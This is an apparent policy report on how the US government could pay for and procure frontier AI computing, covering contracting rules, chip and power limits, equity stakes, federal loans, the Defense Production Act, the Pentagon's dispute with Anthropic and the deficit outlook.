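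The most useful feature for a large AI programme is that officials can order full production from the same company without another competition, provided the Pentagon awarded the prototype competitively and it succeeded. They could therefore hold a contest for a small cluster and then order a giant one from the winner. The Army set a precedent for the scale when it gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, not far below the $29.5 billion the Pentagon wanted for its AI Arsenal. The headsets then had technical problems, and the Army cut the programme back and planned to hold a new competition.

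Officials still have to follow the few rules that apply. In early 2018 the Pentagon announced a production agreement worth up to $950 million with REAN Cloud, a company that moves computer systems to the cloud. Oracle protested, and GAO agreed in May that the Army had not met the conditions for follow-on production. GAO has little power over these agreements, but it can decide whether an agency was allowed to use one.

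This flexibility weakens oversight. Officials have less information about what the work costs a contractor, so they are more likely to overpay. Partly for this reason, ten of the 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined planned to return to standard contracts for production. The Pentagon also could not tell GAO how many prototypes had led to production under standard contracts, so it did not know how well the agreements worked. Overpayment is less of a danger with AI chips, because companies buy them in large numbers and officials could compare prices. It would be harder to judge a fair price for a secure data centre or for exclusive access to a model.

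### Rewriting the acquisition rules

In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to cut the FAR back to provisions required by law or needed for sound procurement. During fiscal 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the rules, issued replacement text for each part, and agencies began using it temporarily in place of the official version. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, many agencies have since signed contracts on the new terms. The council proposed permanent revisions to 20 parts on 23 June 2026 and another 16 on 18 September, and Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* expected final rules before the end of the year.

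The administration says the changes are already saving time. Its clearest example, in the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026), is that agencies now audit fewer low-risk settlements with contractors and close them months sooner. Faster settlements are useful, but they come at the end of a contract and would not bring a new computer into service any earlier. Simpler rules should also save some time before an award. But Congress wrote the competition requirement and the right to protest into law, so rewriting a regulation can't remove either, and an agency running JEDI again under the new rules would face the same lawsuits.

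Some security rules have become stricter. Ward & Berry's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Continues to Progress* describes a standard 72-hour deadline for various security reports and new duties for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information.

Agencies would no longer have to announce large contract awards in press releases and similar statements, according to The National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). They would still have to post the awards on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, so a reporter who knew to look there could find an unclassified AI contract.

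The Pentagon has cut oversight more deeply outside the FAR. Since May 2025 it has reduced its independent weapons-testing office from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Military Times' article of the same title (2026), citing a GAO review, reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new equipment, even though it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. These cuts would matter little for buying a data center, but much more if the Pentagon used the models trained there in weapons, because fewer people would be checking that the systems worked.

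Officials haven't always used the freedom they have. In March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to use other transaction agreements by default for much of its software. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in spending through such methods by December. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes similar worries in Congress, whose defense policy bills for 2027 make only modest further changes. Contracting officers answer personally for bad purchases, so many may prefer procedures they know.

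### Chips

A faster contract lets the government order chips sooner, but it doesn't increase the supply. The department could build Lux quickly because it wanted only about 4,000 chips of a model already on sale. A gigawatt-scale cluster would need roughly half a million. The largest technology companies order in those quantities and reserve factory capacity well ahead, so a new federal buyer would have to wait, pay more or take over another customer's order, unless it used emergency powers to have its own order filled first.

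The department also has to wait for chipmakers to release their newest chips, so no change to the procurement rules would have delivered Discovery, Mission or Vision in 2025. Discovery will use an AMD chip that was not yet available when the department announced the machine, and Mission and Vision will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

### Power

Frontier drew about 21 megawatts when it topped the ranking in 2022. A gigawatt-scale cluster needs almost 50 times as much, and few sites have that much spare electricity. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration signing $1 billion supercomputer deal to advance nuclear power*, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called the two new Oak Ridge machines, Lux and Discovery, "hundreds of megawatts-type systems," and the laboratory planned to work with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, to power them. Su's figure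 must mostly concern Discovery or later expansion, since Lux probably needs only about 10 megawatts.

Burke reports in *SC26* that the difficulty of building at gigawatt scale pushed scientific buyers toward smaller systems in 2026. The government has some advantages because it owns large, secure sites and a major utility. The Department of Energy has invited companies to propose data centers on laboratory land. But someone still has to build the power lines and substations, which can take longer than negotiating the contract for the chips.

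### Pay

The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. Agencies can pay somewhat more for a few critical jobs, but far less than the leading AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers receive nearly that much, but pay packages worth more than $1 million a year are common at the leading companies, largely because employees receive shares.

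The national laboratories can partly avoid the limit because most of their staff work for the contractors that run them, so the federal pay scale does not apply. The government generally reimburses contractors for each employee's pay up to a cap of more than $600,000 a year, and the law lets agencies make exceptions for scientists and engineers. But a laboratory can't offer shares in a fast-growing company, and paying AI researchers several times as much as senior physicists would cause resentment.

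If the government hired a company to train the model, the company would set the salaries and the pay limit would hardly matter. But the government would still need enough experts of its own to write the requirements, judge the bids and tell whether the finished model was what it had paid for.

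## Equity stakes, loans and the Defense Production Act

In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired almost a tenth of Intel without asking Congress for any money. The Commerce Department paid Intel grants it had already promised and took shares in return. Since then, Trump has talked about public stakes in the leading AI companies. Presidents can also lend money, or use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies fill federal orders first. None of these tools requires a new annual appropriation, but each has a legal limit that matters for a frontier training run.

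### How Intel's grants became shares

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Intel agreed to give the government shares on 22 August and received $5.7 billion five days later. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, describes two sets of payments:

| Source of the money | Amount ($bn) | Shares (m) | Price per share | When the government gets the shares |
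|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of Intel's CHIPS Act award for plants | 5.69 | 274.6 | $20.74 | 27 August 2025 |
| Secure Enclave, for military chips | 3.17 | 158.7 | $20.00 | As Intel receives each payment |
| Total | 8.87 | 433.3 | $20.47 | |

The holding came to 9.9 percent of the company, according to Intel's announcement. The government paid less than the market price and got the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business within five years. In return, Commerce must normally vote as Intel's board recommends, so the shares give the government little control.

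The Intel deal needed no new law because Congress had appropriated the money in 2022 and Commerce had already promised it to Intel. The CHIPS Act lets the commerce secretary make agreements on whatever terms the secretary considers appropriate, and it doesn't mention shares. Officials therefore only had to amend an existing contract. Intel told investors when the deal closed that the amendment removed the milestones, the workforce policies and a requirement that Intel share some of its profits from successful projects. Intel still can't spend the money on dividends or share buybacks.

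Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable." One possible objection is that Congress provided the money to get plants built, but Commerce gave up the milestones that tied payment to construction. Another is that a 1945 law stops agencies from acquiring a corporation to act for the government without Congress's approval, though that law probably doesn't apply to a 10% stake in a company that still runs itself.

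A court may never rule on these doubts, because Intel agreed to the deal and ordinary taxpayers generally can't sue over how the government spends money. Shareholders whose stakes shrank have a better claim, but mainly against Intel's directors.

The deal also created no new money. Intel sold almost a tenth of itself for a sum it could have earned as grants by finishing its projects, and it gave up its right to those grants. In return, it got the money sooner and without the conditions. The government got an asset that it might later sell at a profit, but Commerce could not spend that profit on an AI cluster, because a law from 1849 requires officials to pay money they receive for the government into the Treasury unless Congress has let them keep it.

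A president could repeat the method only where Congress has already provided money and the recipient has not yet received all of it. In April 2026, about $18 billion in grants for chip plants remained unpaid. Commerce could try to turn all of it into shares, but that would not buy any AI computing.

### Public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both called for public stakes in much stronger companies. Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on 2 June, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, appoint directors and pay dividends to the public, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

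Trump was much less specific. He told reporters three days later that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he had spoken to all the companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) cites a report by the news site NOTUS that officials and AI executives had discussed a voluntary transfer of shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. By July 2026 Altman was suggesting that each leading company give up 5 percent, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

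Neither idea had become law by early December. Even a voluntary transfer of shares would probably require legislation. American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, a critique from a center-right think tank, points out that Congress would have to create the fund and choose an agency to hold the shares. Congress would also have to decide how the fund could invest, when it could sell and who would get the proceeds. An existing law lets the Treasury accept gifts of shares, but only to sell them and pay down the national debt.

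Sanders's bill would face more obstacles. Because the tax would raise revenue, supporters could try to pass it through reconciliation, but the Byrd rule could block the provisions on voting and board seats. The companies would almost certainly sue. They could argue that the tax was a seizure of property, or that it was a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

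David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could give officials a tool for surveillance and censorship. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* similarly argues, from a free-market position, that a government that shares in companies' profits will end up directing them, especially if it also regulates them and buys from them.

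The American Action Forum's best argument is that a government that owned half of several rival AI companies would have little reason to want them to compete, and its directors could coordinate the whole industry. But for supporters of a national AI project, this might be the main attraction, because a common owner would be well placed to pool the companies' computing, as Berg and Ho assumed a national project would do.

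Other critics think the companies would benefit too much. Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that lose billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer." OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

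### Owning shares and paying for computing

Owning shares in an AI company would not by itself fund a training run. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion on paper, roughly the price of a gigawatt-scale data center. But if the company gave those shares to the government, it would have no more cash for chips than before. The government could sell the shares, though selling so many would probably push down the price, and Congress would have to appropriate the proceeds before an agency could spend them.

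The company would get new cash if the government bought newly issued shares. That purchase would need an appropriation, just as buying a cluster would. The government would also need a contract to use the company's chips or models, because a small shareholder has no right to either.

A stake as large as 50 percent might let the government press a company to train a model for public use with the company's own money, since the government would have half the votes and seats on the board. Of the proposals, this probably comes closest to funding a frontier run without an appropriation. But directors generally have to consider the interests of all shareholders, so the others would have grounds to sue if the run made no commercial sense.

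### Nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic completely, but only if the companies fail financially. They argue that this could well happen. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. The leading models are also similar, and open models that companies can run cheaply are only a few months behind. The two companies might therefore never make lasting profits, even though many people find their products useful.

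In that case, Schneier and Nathan Sanders would divide each company in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, with Congress overseeing them, while local or regional utilities would run the computing under strict rules on prices. They argue that public ownership would make models more open and end the waste of several companies training similar models.

The proposal is an essay, not a bill, and its condition had not been met when the essay was written. Anthropic's annualized revenue was close to $47 billion in May 2026, and the company was on course for its first profitable quarter. OpenAI's projected losses fit the argument better than Anthropic's finances do.

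If a company failed, Congress would need to create the new agency and provide money to buy the business, though the price might be low. In 2009 the Treasury took about 61 percent of General Motors in its bankruptcy, using money that Congress had already provided for the bank rescue. But running an AI company costs far more than buying a bankrupt one. The labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so the government might take over large bills without getting many data centers.

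Schneier and Nathan Sanders would also match salaries to civil service pay, which would probably drive away many of the researchers who make the companies worth saving. They accept that risk, and they want to limit the computing used for training according to its public benefit. Their plan might give the government a frontier lab, but it does not aim to outspend private companies.

### How a small appropriation supports a large loan

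Since the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, Congress has had to provide only the amount the government expects to lose on a loan. The Treasury borrows the rest, and borrowers' repayments are supposed to cover it. The expected loss includes missed payments and any interest discount, adjusted because money repaid later is worth less than money now.

Suppose a department lends a company $50 billion for a gigawatt-scale data center, at the same interest rate the Treasury pays. Officials think there is a 25 percent chance that the company will default. If it does, they expect to recover 60 percent of the loan and lose the other 40 percent. The expected loss is 25 percent of 40 percent, or 10 percent, so Congress must appropriate $5 billion. The result depends heavily on these estimates:

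| Chance of default | Share recovered after default | Expected loss | Appropriation for a $50bn loan | Loans that $1bn would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4% | $2bn | $25bn |
| 25% | 60% | 10% | $5bn | $10bn |
| 25% | 20% | 20% | $10bn | $5bn |

The last row may be the most realistic for AI. A lender can seize a power plant from a failed borrower and sell it years later, but AI chips would be worth little by then. Officials who want to lend more therefore have an incentive to estimate recoveries optimistically. If they are wrong, a permanent appropriation covers the extra loss without another vote in Congress.

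Two departments already have very high lending limits. Since 2022 the Department of Energy has been able to guarantee up to $250 billion in loans for energy infrastructure, and the 2025 reconciliation law provided $1 billion toward the expected losses. The same law gave the Pentagon $500 million to support up to $100 billion in loans for critical minerals and related industries.

These limits are much higher than the appropriations behind them can support. The Department of Energy could use its full $250 billion only if it expected to lose no more than 0.4 percent; for the Pentagon, the maximum is 0.5 percent. At a 10 percent expected loss, the two appropriations would support about $10 billion and $5 billion. Energy Department borrowers can pay the expected loss themselves, which lets the appropriation support more borrowing but makes the loan more expensive.

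The purposes are limited too. The energy programme can finance power for a data center but not the chips inside it. In November 2025, for example, the department lent $1 billion toward restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which has a contract to sell its power to Microsoft.

The Pentagon also wanted a National Security Investment Fund, with $1 billion in 2027. According to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, the fund was meant to correct underinvestment in factories, energy, communications networks and logistics. That could include power for data centers, though the list doesn't mention AI computing. If Congress let the fund use its $1 billion to cover loan losses, it could support $10 billion in lending at a 10 percent loss rate. But the money was part of the failed $350 billion reconciliation package, so the fund never started.

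Any federal loan also needs a borrower that can repay it. A company that rents out computing can repay from its rental income, but a government training run has no income. An agency could promise to rent the company's cluster, but if the lease covered most of the chips' useful life, budget rules would generally treat it as a purchase and require the agency to budget the full cost at the start. Loans therefore suit a private cluster from which the government rents a modest share.

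### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept federal orders for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to increase the supply of something the country needs for defense. The law defines defense broadly enough to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure.

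A priority order could move an agency to the front of Nvidia's queue for chips, and the law would protect Nvidia from lawsuits by the customers it kept waiting. But the agency would still have to pay for the chips. The order also wouldn't bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so the government would mostly be diverting chips from American companies rather than adding to the supply.

Renting is more promising. A president could order a cloud company to lease a large cluster for three months, which would cost a few hundred million dollars instead of $50 billion. The Pentagon might find that much in its existing budget if an appropriation already covered such a lease. The company would lose its cluster for those months, and its customers would suffer, so it would probably challenge the order in court.

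According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Judges tend to defer to presidents on such questions, but a training run with no clear military purpose would be hard to defend.

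The limits on purchases and subsidies are weaker than they look. Congress must pass a law before the government spends more than $50 million on fixing any one shortage, but the president can waive this requirement in a national emergency or to prevent a shortage that would severely impair national defense. Presidents have done so fairly regularly, including Biden in February 2023 and Trump in April 2026.

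In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. It used the Defense Production Act to do so, although the act doesn't explicitly authorize buying shares.

### Money and renewal

Money is a more serious limit. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion from one pandemic law. The act's fund can normally carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, and the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, minerals and munitions.

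The 2025 reconciliation law added $1 billion in Defense Production Act funds, available until September 2027. Republicans left out further instructions so that the provision would comply with budget rules, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). By late October 2026, the administration had announced up to $592 million of this money for coal plants, a coal export terminal, power lines and a gas pipeline. Roll Call noted that some of the projects would help Republicans in close races.

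An AI programme could follow this model. Congress could put $50 billion into the fund through reconciliation, without attaching conditions that might violate the Byrd rule, and the president could declare AI computing essential to national defense, as Trump did with the power grid and natural gas. Officials would then have unusual freedom in choosing what to buy. But after seeing how the administration used $1 billion, Democrats would have good reason to oppose the funding.

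The act also keeps expiring. The annual defense policy law extended it from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft for the next stopgap funding bill, would extend it to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). The administration was still using the act in October, which suggests that the final law kept the extension.

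Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times, so another extension is likely. Short lapses still happen, most recently in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, although they can arguably place priority orders under existing contracts. A large computing contract signed before a lapse would therefore offer some protection.

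A House bill would renew the act for longer, until 2031, but with tighter rules. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, though no senator had introduced a matching bill by August. The bill would allow priority orders only in declared emergencies or disasters, so a president would have to declare an emergency before using them to get AI chips. It would bar the government from using the act to acquire 15 percent or more of a company. It would also end the president's power to waive the spending limit, but would let officials exceed a higher threshold of $100 million by notifying Congress.

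### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration considered using the Defense Production Act against an AI company in February 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon the previous July. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

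On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to take the software without Anthropic's agreement or to declare the company a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to the military and the second that it was a danger to it.

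It was unclear whether the act could force Anthropic to comply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the answer depended on what the government demanded. An order for the service Anthropic already sold would have been close to a normal priority order. An order to remove the restrictions would have been harder to justify, because suppliers can normally insist on their regular terms. If the Pentagon had demanded a retrained model, it would have been ordering a product Anthropic did not sell.

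The courts never had to decide, because by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favor of a supply-chain risk designation and a government-wide ban, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In August a judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation," according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling supported limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

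The dispute gives a president little guidance on forcing a company to train a model. A new frontier model built to government specifications is even less like an ordinary product than a version of Claude without restrictions. The act gives officials a stronger claim to chips and rented computing, which companies already sell on standard terms. The government would still need skilled people to carry out the run, and the act gives it no power to make researchers work.

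### Taking a data center

The original Defense Production Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who seized a data center without other authority from Congress would probably lose in court. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman in 1952 after he seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. An old draft law still lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but only for goods whose purchase Congress has authorized.

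Even if the government seized a data center lawfully, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the owner just compensation, which normally means market value. For a gigawatt-scale data center, that could be $50 billion. If the owner sued and won, the Treasury could pay the judgment from a permanent appropriation, so Congress might not have to vote on the payment. But taxpayers would pay about as much as if the government had bought the data center.

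## Deficits, elections and public support

The Treasury would have to borrow much of the money for a frontier cluster, however the government acquired it. It already borrows more than a quarter of what it spends. Any new AI programme will also need votes from both parties, because Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and a Republican holds the White House until January 2029.

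### The deficit, the debt and interest

The government took in $5.4 trillion in fiscal 2026 and spent $7.4 trillion. The deficit of $1.99 trillion was the largest in five years, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Part of the increase came from $145 billion in refunds after the Supreme Court ruled against many of President Trump's tariffs.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget analyst, had expected a somewhat smaller deficit. The table compares CBO's February projections in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) with the results Reuters and Ma (2026) took from Treasury data in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*. Debt held by the public leaves out what the government owes to its own trust funds.

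| | 2026 projected | 2026 actual | 2027 projected | 2036 projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit ($bn) | 1,853 | 1,990 | 1,887 | 3,115 |
| Net interest ($bn) | 1,039 | 1,050 | 1,108 | 2,144 |
| Debt held by the public (% of GDP) | 101 | about 100 | 102 | 120 |

CBO put the federal deficit for October, the first month of fiscal 2027, at $409 billion, which is $125 billion more than a year earlier (Rainey, 2026, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*). About $30 billion of that increase came from the timing of weekends and holidays.

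CBO's February projections probably underestimate interest costs. CBO assumed that the government would pay 4.1 percent on ten-year borrowing in 2026, but by mid-October investors were demanding more than 5 percent. About a third of the publicly held debt falls due within a year, so the Treasury will soon have to refinance it at current rates. CBO estimates that deficits through 2036 would grow by nearly $2 trillion if rates averaged half a percentage point above the forecast, and by $6 trillion if they averaged one and a half points above it. *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026) reports these estimates. It was published by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits.

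CBO estimates that the 2025 reconciliation law adds $4.7 trillion to deficits from 2026 through 2035, including interest and the law's effects on the economy. In February CBO expected higher tariffs to offset $3 trillion of the increase in projected deficits, but that was before the Supreme Court's ruling.

### What $100 billion a year would add

Suppose the government spent $100 billion a year on AI from 2027 through 2036 and borrowed all of it. If it paid 4.3 percent interest, CBO's forecast for ten-year notes in 2027, the interest would be about $2 billion in the first year and $49 billion in the tenth.

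| | CBO projection ($bn) | Added by the AI programme ($bn) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit, 2027 | 1,887 | 102 | 5% |
| Deficit, 2036 | 3,115 | 149 | 5% |
| Net interest, 2036 | 2,144 | 49 | 2% |
| Debt held by the public, 2036 | 56,152 | 1,244 | 2% |
| Discretionary spending, 2027 | 1,882 | 100 | 5% |

AI spending would total $1 trillion and add $244 billion in interest, or $289 billion at a 5 percent rate. Figures in *The February 2026 CBO Baseline*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, allow a rough check. New laws had added about $2.7 trillion to projected ten-year deficits before interest, plus $742 billion in interest. That is a ratio of 28 percent, which would mean about $280 billion in interest on $1 trillion.

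The AI programme would therefore cost about a quarter as much as the 2025 law, and less than a lasting half-point rise in interest rates. It would still make the federal debt harder to stabilise. Gale and Auerbach (2026) calculate that keeping debt in 2056 at its current share of GDP would take immediate and permanent tax increases or spending cuts worth 2.33 percent of GDP. That is equivalent to raising income tax revenue by 27 percent. A permanent AI programme costing 0.3 percent of GDP, roughly $100 billion today, would increase the necessary correction by about an eighth.

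A flat $100 billion may also be too low. If the programme's budget doubled every year, as the cost of the largest training runs has recently done, it would reach $800 billion in the fourth year, not far below the $903 billion that Congress provided for defense in the 2026 annual bills.

An AI programme costing even $100 billion would stand out in the annual spending bills. It would equal almost 12 percent of the $857 billion in nondefense funding that CBO counts for 2026. According to the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline*, the administration requested $145 billion in discretionary money for veterans in 2027 and $40.8 billion for the Justice Department, less than half the cost of the AI programme. Comparisons in *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) imply that the administration requested less than $117 billion in discretionary money for the health department and less than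 $88 billion for the Education Department, which is also less than the programme would cost.

Cutting other programmes to pay for the AI programme would be difficult. The administration's 2027 request offset its higher defense spending on paper by cutting $2.6 trillion from nondefense programmes over ten years. Under that plan, nondefense spending would fall to 1.4 percent of GDP by 2036, less than half its lowest level between 1962 and 2025. Yet even that plan cut regular nondefense funding by only $47 billion in its first year, less than half what the AI programme would need.

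However, the deficit would mostly rise in the years after the vote. CBO expected the Pentagon's $350 billion package, which included the AI Arsenal, to add only $15 billion of spending in 2027, rising to a peak of $113 billion in 2029. Members who vote for a large data center in 2027 could face voters in November 2028 before the Treasury has paid most of the bills.

### Do deficits stop Congress?

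Congress has long ignored its own limits. The Senate Budget Committee's *FY 2026 Budget Resolution* planned a deficit of $1.44 trillion for 2026, about $550 billion less than the actual deficit. The resolution the Senate passed put publicly held debt at $42.4 trillion in 2035, while CBO's projections imply about $53 trillion.

Legal limits have not worked much better. A 2010 law requires automatic cuts when new tax or mandatory spending laws add to the deficit, but Congress has always prevented them, including after the 2025 reconciliation law. To pass that law, Senate Republicans counted the extension of expiring tax cuts as costing nothing, on the grounds that it left tax rates unchanged. The last enforceable caps on annual appropriations applied to fiscal 2025. CBO notes that the president's 2027 budget request did not include totals for the deficit or the debt.

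The main counterevidence is the failure of the 2026 defense package. According to *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026), many Republicans did not want to spend their last weeks in power adding to the debt. This is hard to take entirely at face value, since almost all of them had voted for the 2025 law and its tax cuts.

A thin majority also lets a few members who sincerely worry about debt defeat a bill that most of their party supports. House Republicans adopted their smaller plan by only two votes, and CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"* reports that the Senate's Republican leader did not know whether he had the votes for the full package. The Democrats' larger majorities will give individual members less of this power.

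Interest costs rise without a vote in Congress, and they limit what it can spend. Net interest grew by about $80 billion in fiscal 2026, almost enough to pay for a year of the AI programme. Auerbach and Gale, in *An update on the federal budget outlook*, also find large deficits before interest, even though the projections mostly assume nearly full employment. A stronger job market would therefore do little to reduce them. But nobody knows at what level of debt investors would refuse to lend, and until then the Treasury can pay for a cluster.

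Congress also limits how much the Treasury may borrow, and the 2025 law raised that limit to $41.1 trillion. Total debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026, so the Treasury will probably reach the limit in 2027 unless Congress raises it. In 2011 and 2023, when government was divided, Republicans obtained caps on annual spending in return for raising the limit. Democrats have been less willing to bargain this way, but any new caps would make it much harder to start a $100 billion programme through the annual bills.

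A federal training run would help the budget only if it produced something valuable that companies would not have built, or would have built much later. Some supporters of AI spending would argue that it could pay for itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that growth of 3 percent a year would bring the debt under control, and CBO already expects generative AI to raise productivity. But the economy would gain much of that growth whoever trained the models.

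The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *Federal Policymakers Should Raise Revenue to Address Fiscal and Investment Deficits* that the country has too little public investment as well as too much borrowing, and that it should raise more revenue to address both. Democrats who accept this could support public research computing, but they might want taxes on AI companies to pay for it.

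Debt has rarely stopped Congress from passing something a majority badly wanted, but it gives members a respectable reason to refuse things they want less. Both parties use it that way. The Democratic side of the Senate Budget Committee titled a September press release *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026). Democrats would probably raise the same objection to a large AI request from Trump unless it included something they wanted.

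### Congress from January 2027

Democrats gained seven Senate seats in the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, they will hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, and the Associated Press estimated that they would finish with about 255 of the 435 House seats. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicts that investigations in both chambers will hamper Trump's last two years in office.

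The result means Republicans can no longer use reconciliation. Democrats could start the process, because the president does not sign a budget resolution, but Trump could veto the resulting bill. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 35 House Republicans and up to 13 Republican senators to override a veto. So neither party can fund AI on its own until at least January 2029, and then only if it wins the White House and both chambers.

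A bipartisan deal could still use reconciliation. President Clinton vetoed a Republican reconciliation bill in 1995 but signed two in 1997 after negotiating with the Republicans who controlled Congress. There would be little reason to use it for an AI deal, though, because an ordinary bill would avoid the Byrd rule, and Democrats would need only six Republican senators to reach 60 votes, which should be possible if Trump supported the bill.

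A deal with Democrats could be expensive. The White House said it had chosen reconciliation to keep defense increases from being "taken hostage by Democrats" who wanted more nondefense spending. From January it will have to bargain with them. In 2013 and 2015, budget deals under divided government raised the caps on defense and nondefense spending by equal amounts. If Democrats insisted on the same terms, a $100 billion AI programme in the defense budget would require $200 billion in new spending.

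AI was also not at the top of either side's list of priorities in early December. Hakeem Jeffries, the presumptive speaker, said he and Trump had concentrated on healthcare and immigration when they spoke on 3 December, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

### Supporters and opponents

The strongest advocates of federal AI funding are in the administration, which requested funds for military and scientific AI computing in 2026. Republicans who favor higher defense spending are their most natural allies in Congress, although Senate appropriators put missiles and ships first.

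Some Democrats want federal investment too. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, joined one other Democratic senator and two Republicans in recommending that Congress gradually raise spending on nondefense AI to at least $32 billion a year. Members of both parties have also backed bills to give university researchers shared computing. But the four senators wanted to spread the money over research, chip design, testing and other work, so their support for that plan is little evidence of whether they would fund one giant cluster.

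Opposition to subsidizing rich companies also crosses party lines. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested the government might guarantee some borrowing for AI chips. After a backlash, the company said it was not seeking a guarantee, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also objected to a bailout. Free-market groups on the right dislike public stakes in AI companies for related reasons.

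A government that bought its own cluster would get computers for its money, unlike one that bailed out a company. Critics could still object that much of the money would go to Nvidia, and a senator who had just voted against more money for schools would find that hard to explain. If an AI programme spent all of its $100 billion on gigawatt-scale data centers, Nvidia would receive roughly $60 billion to $70 billion a year, based on its chief executive's 2025 estimate.

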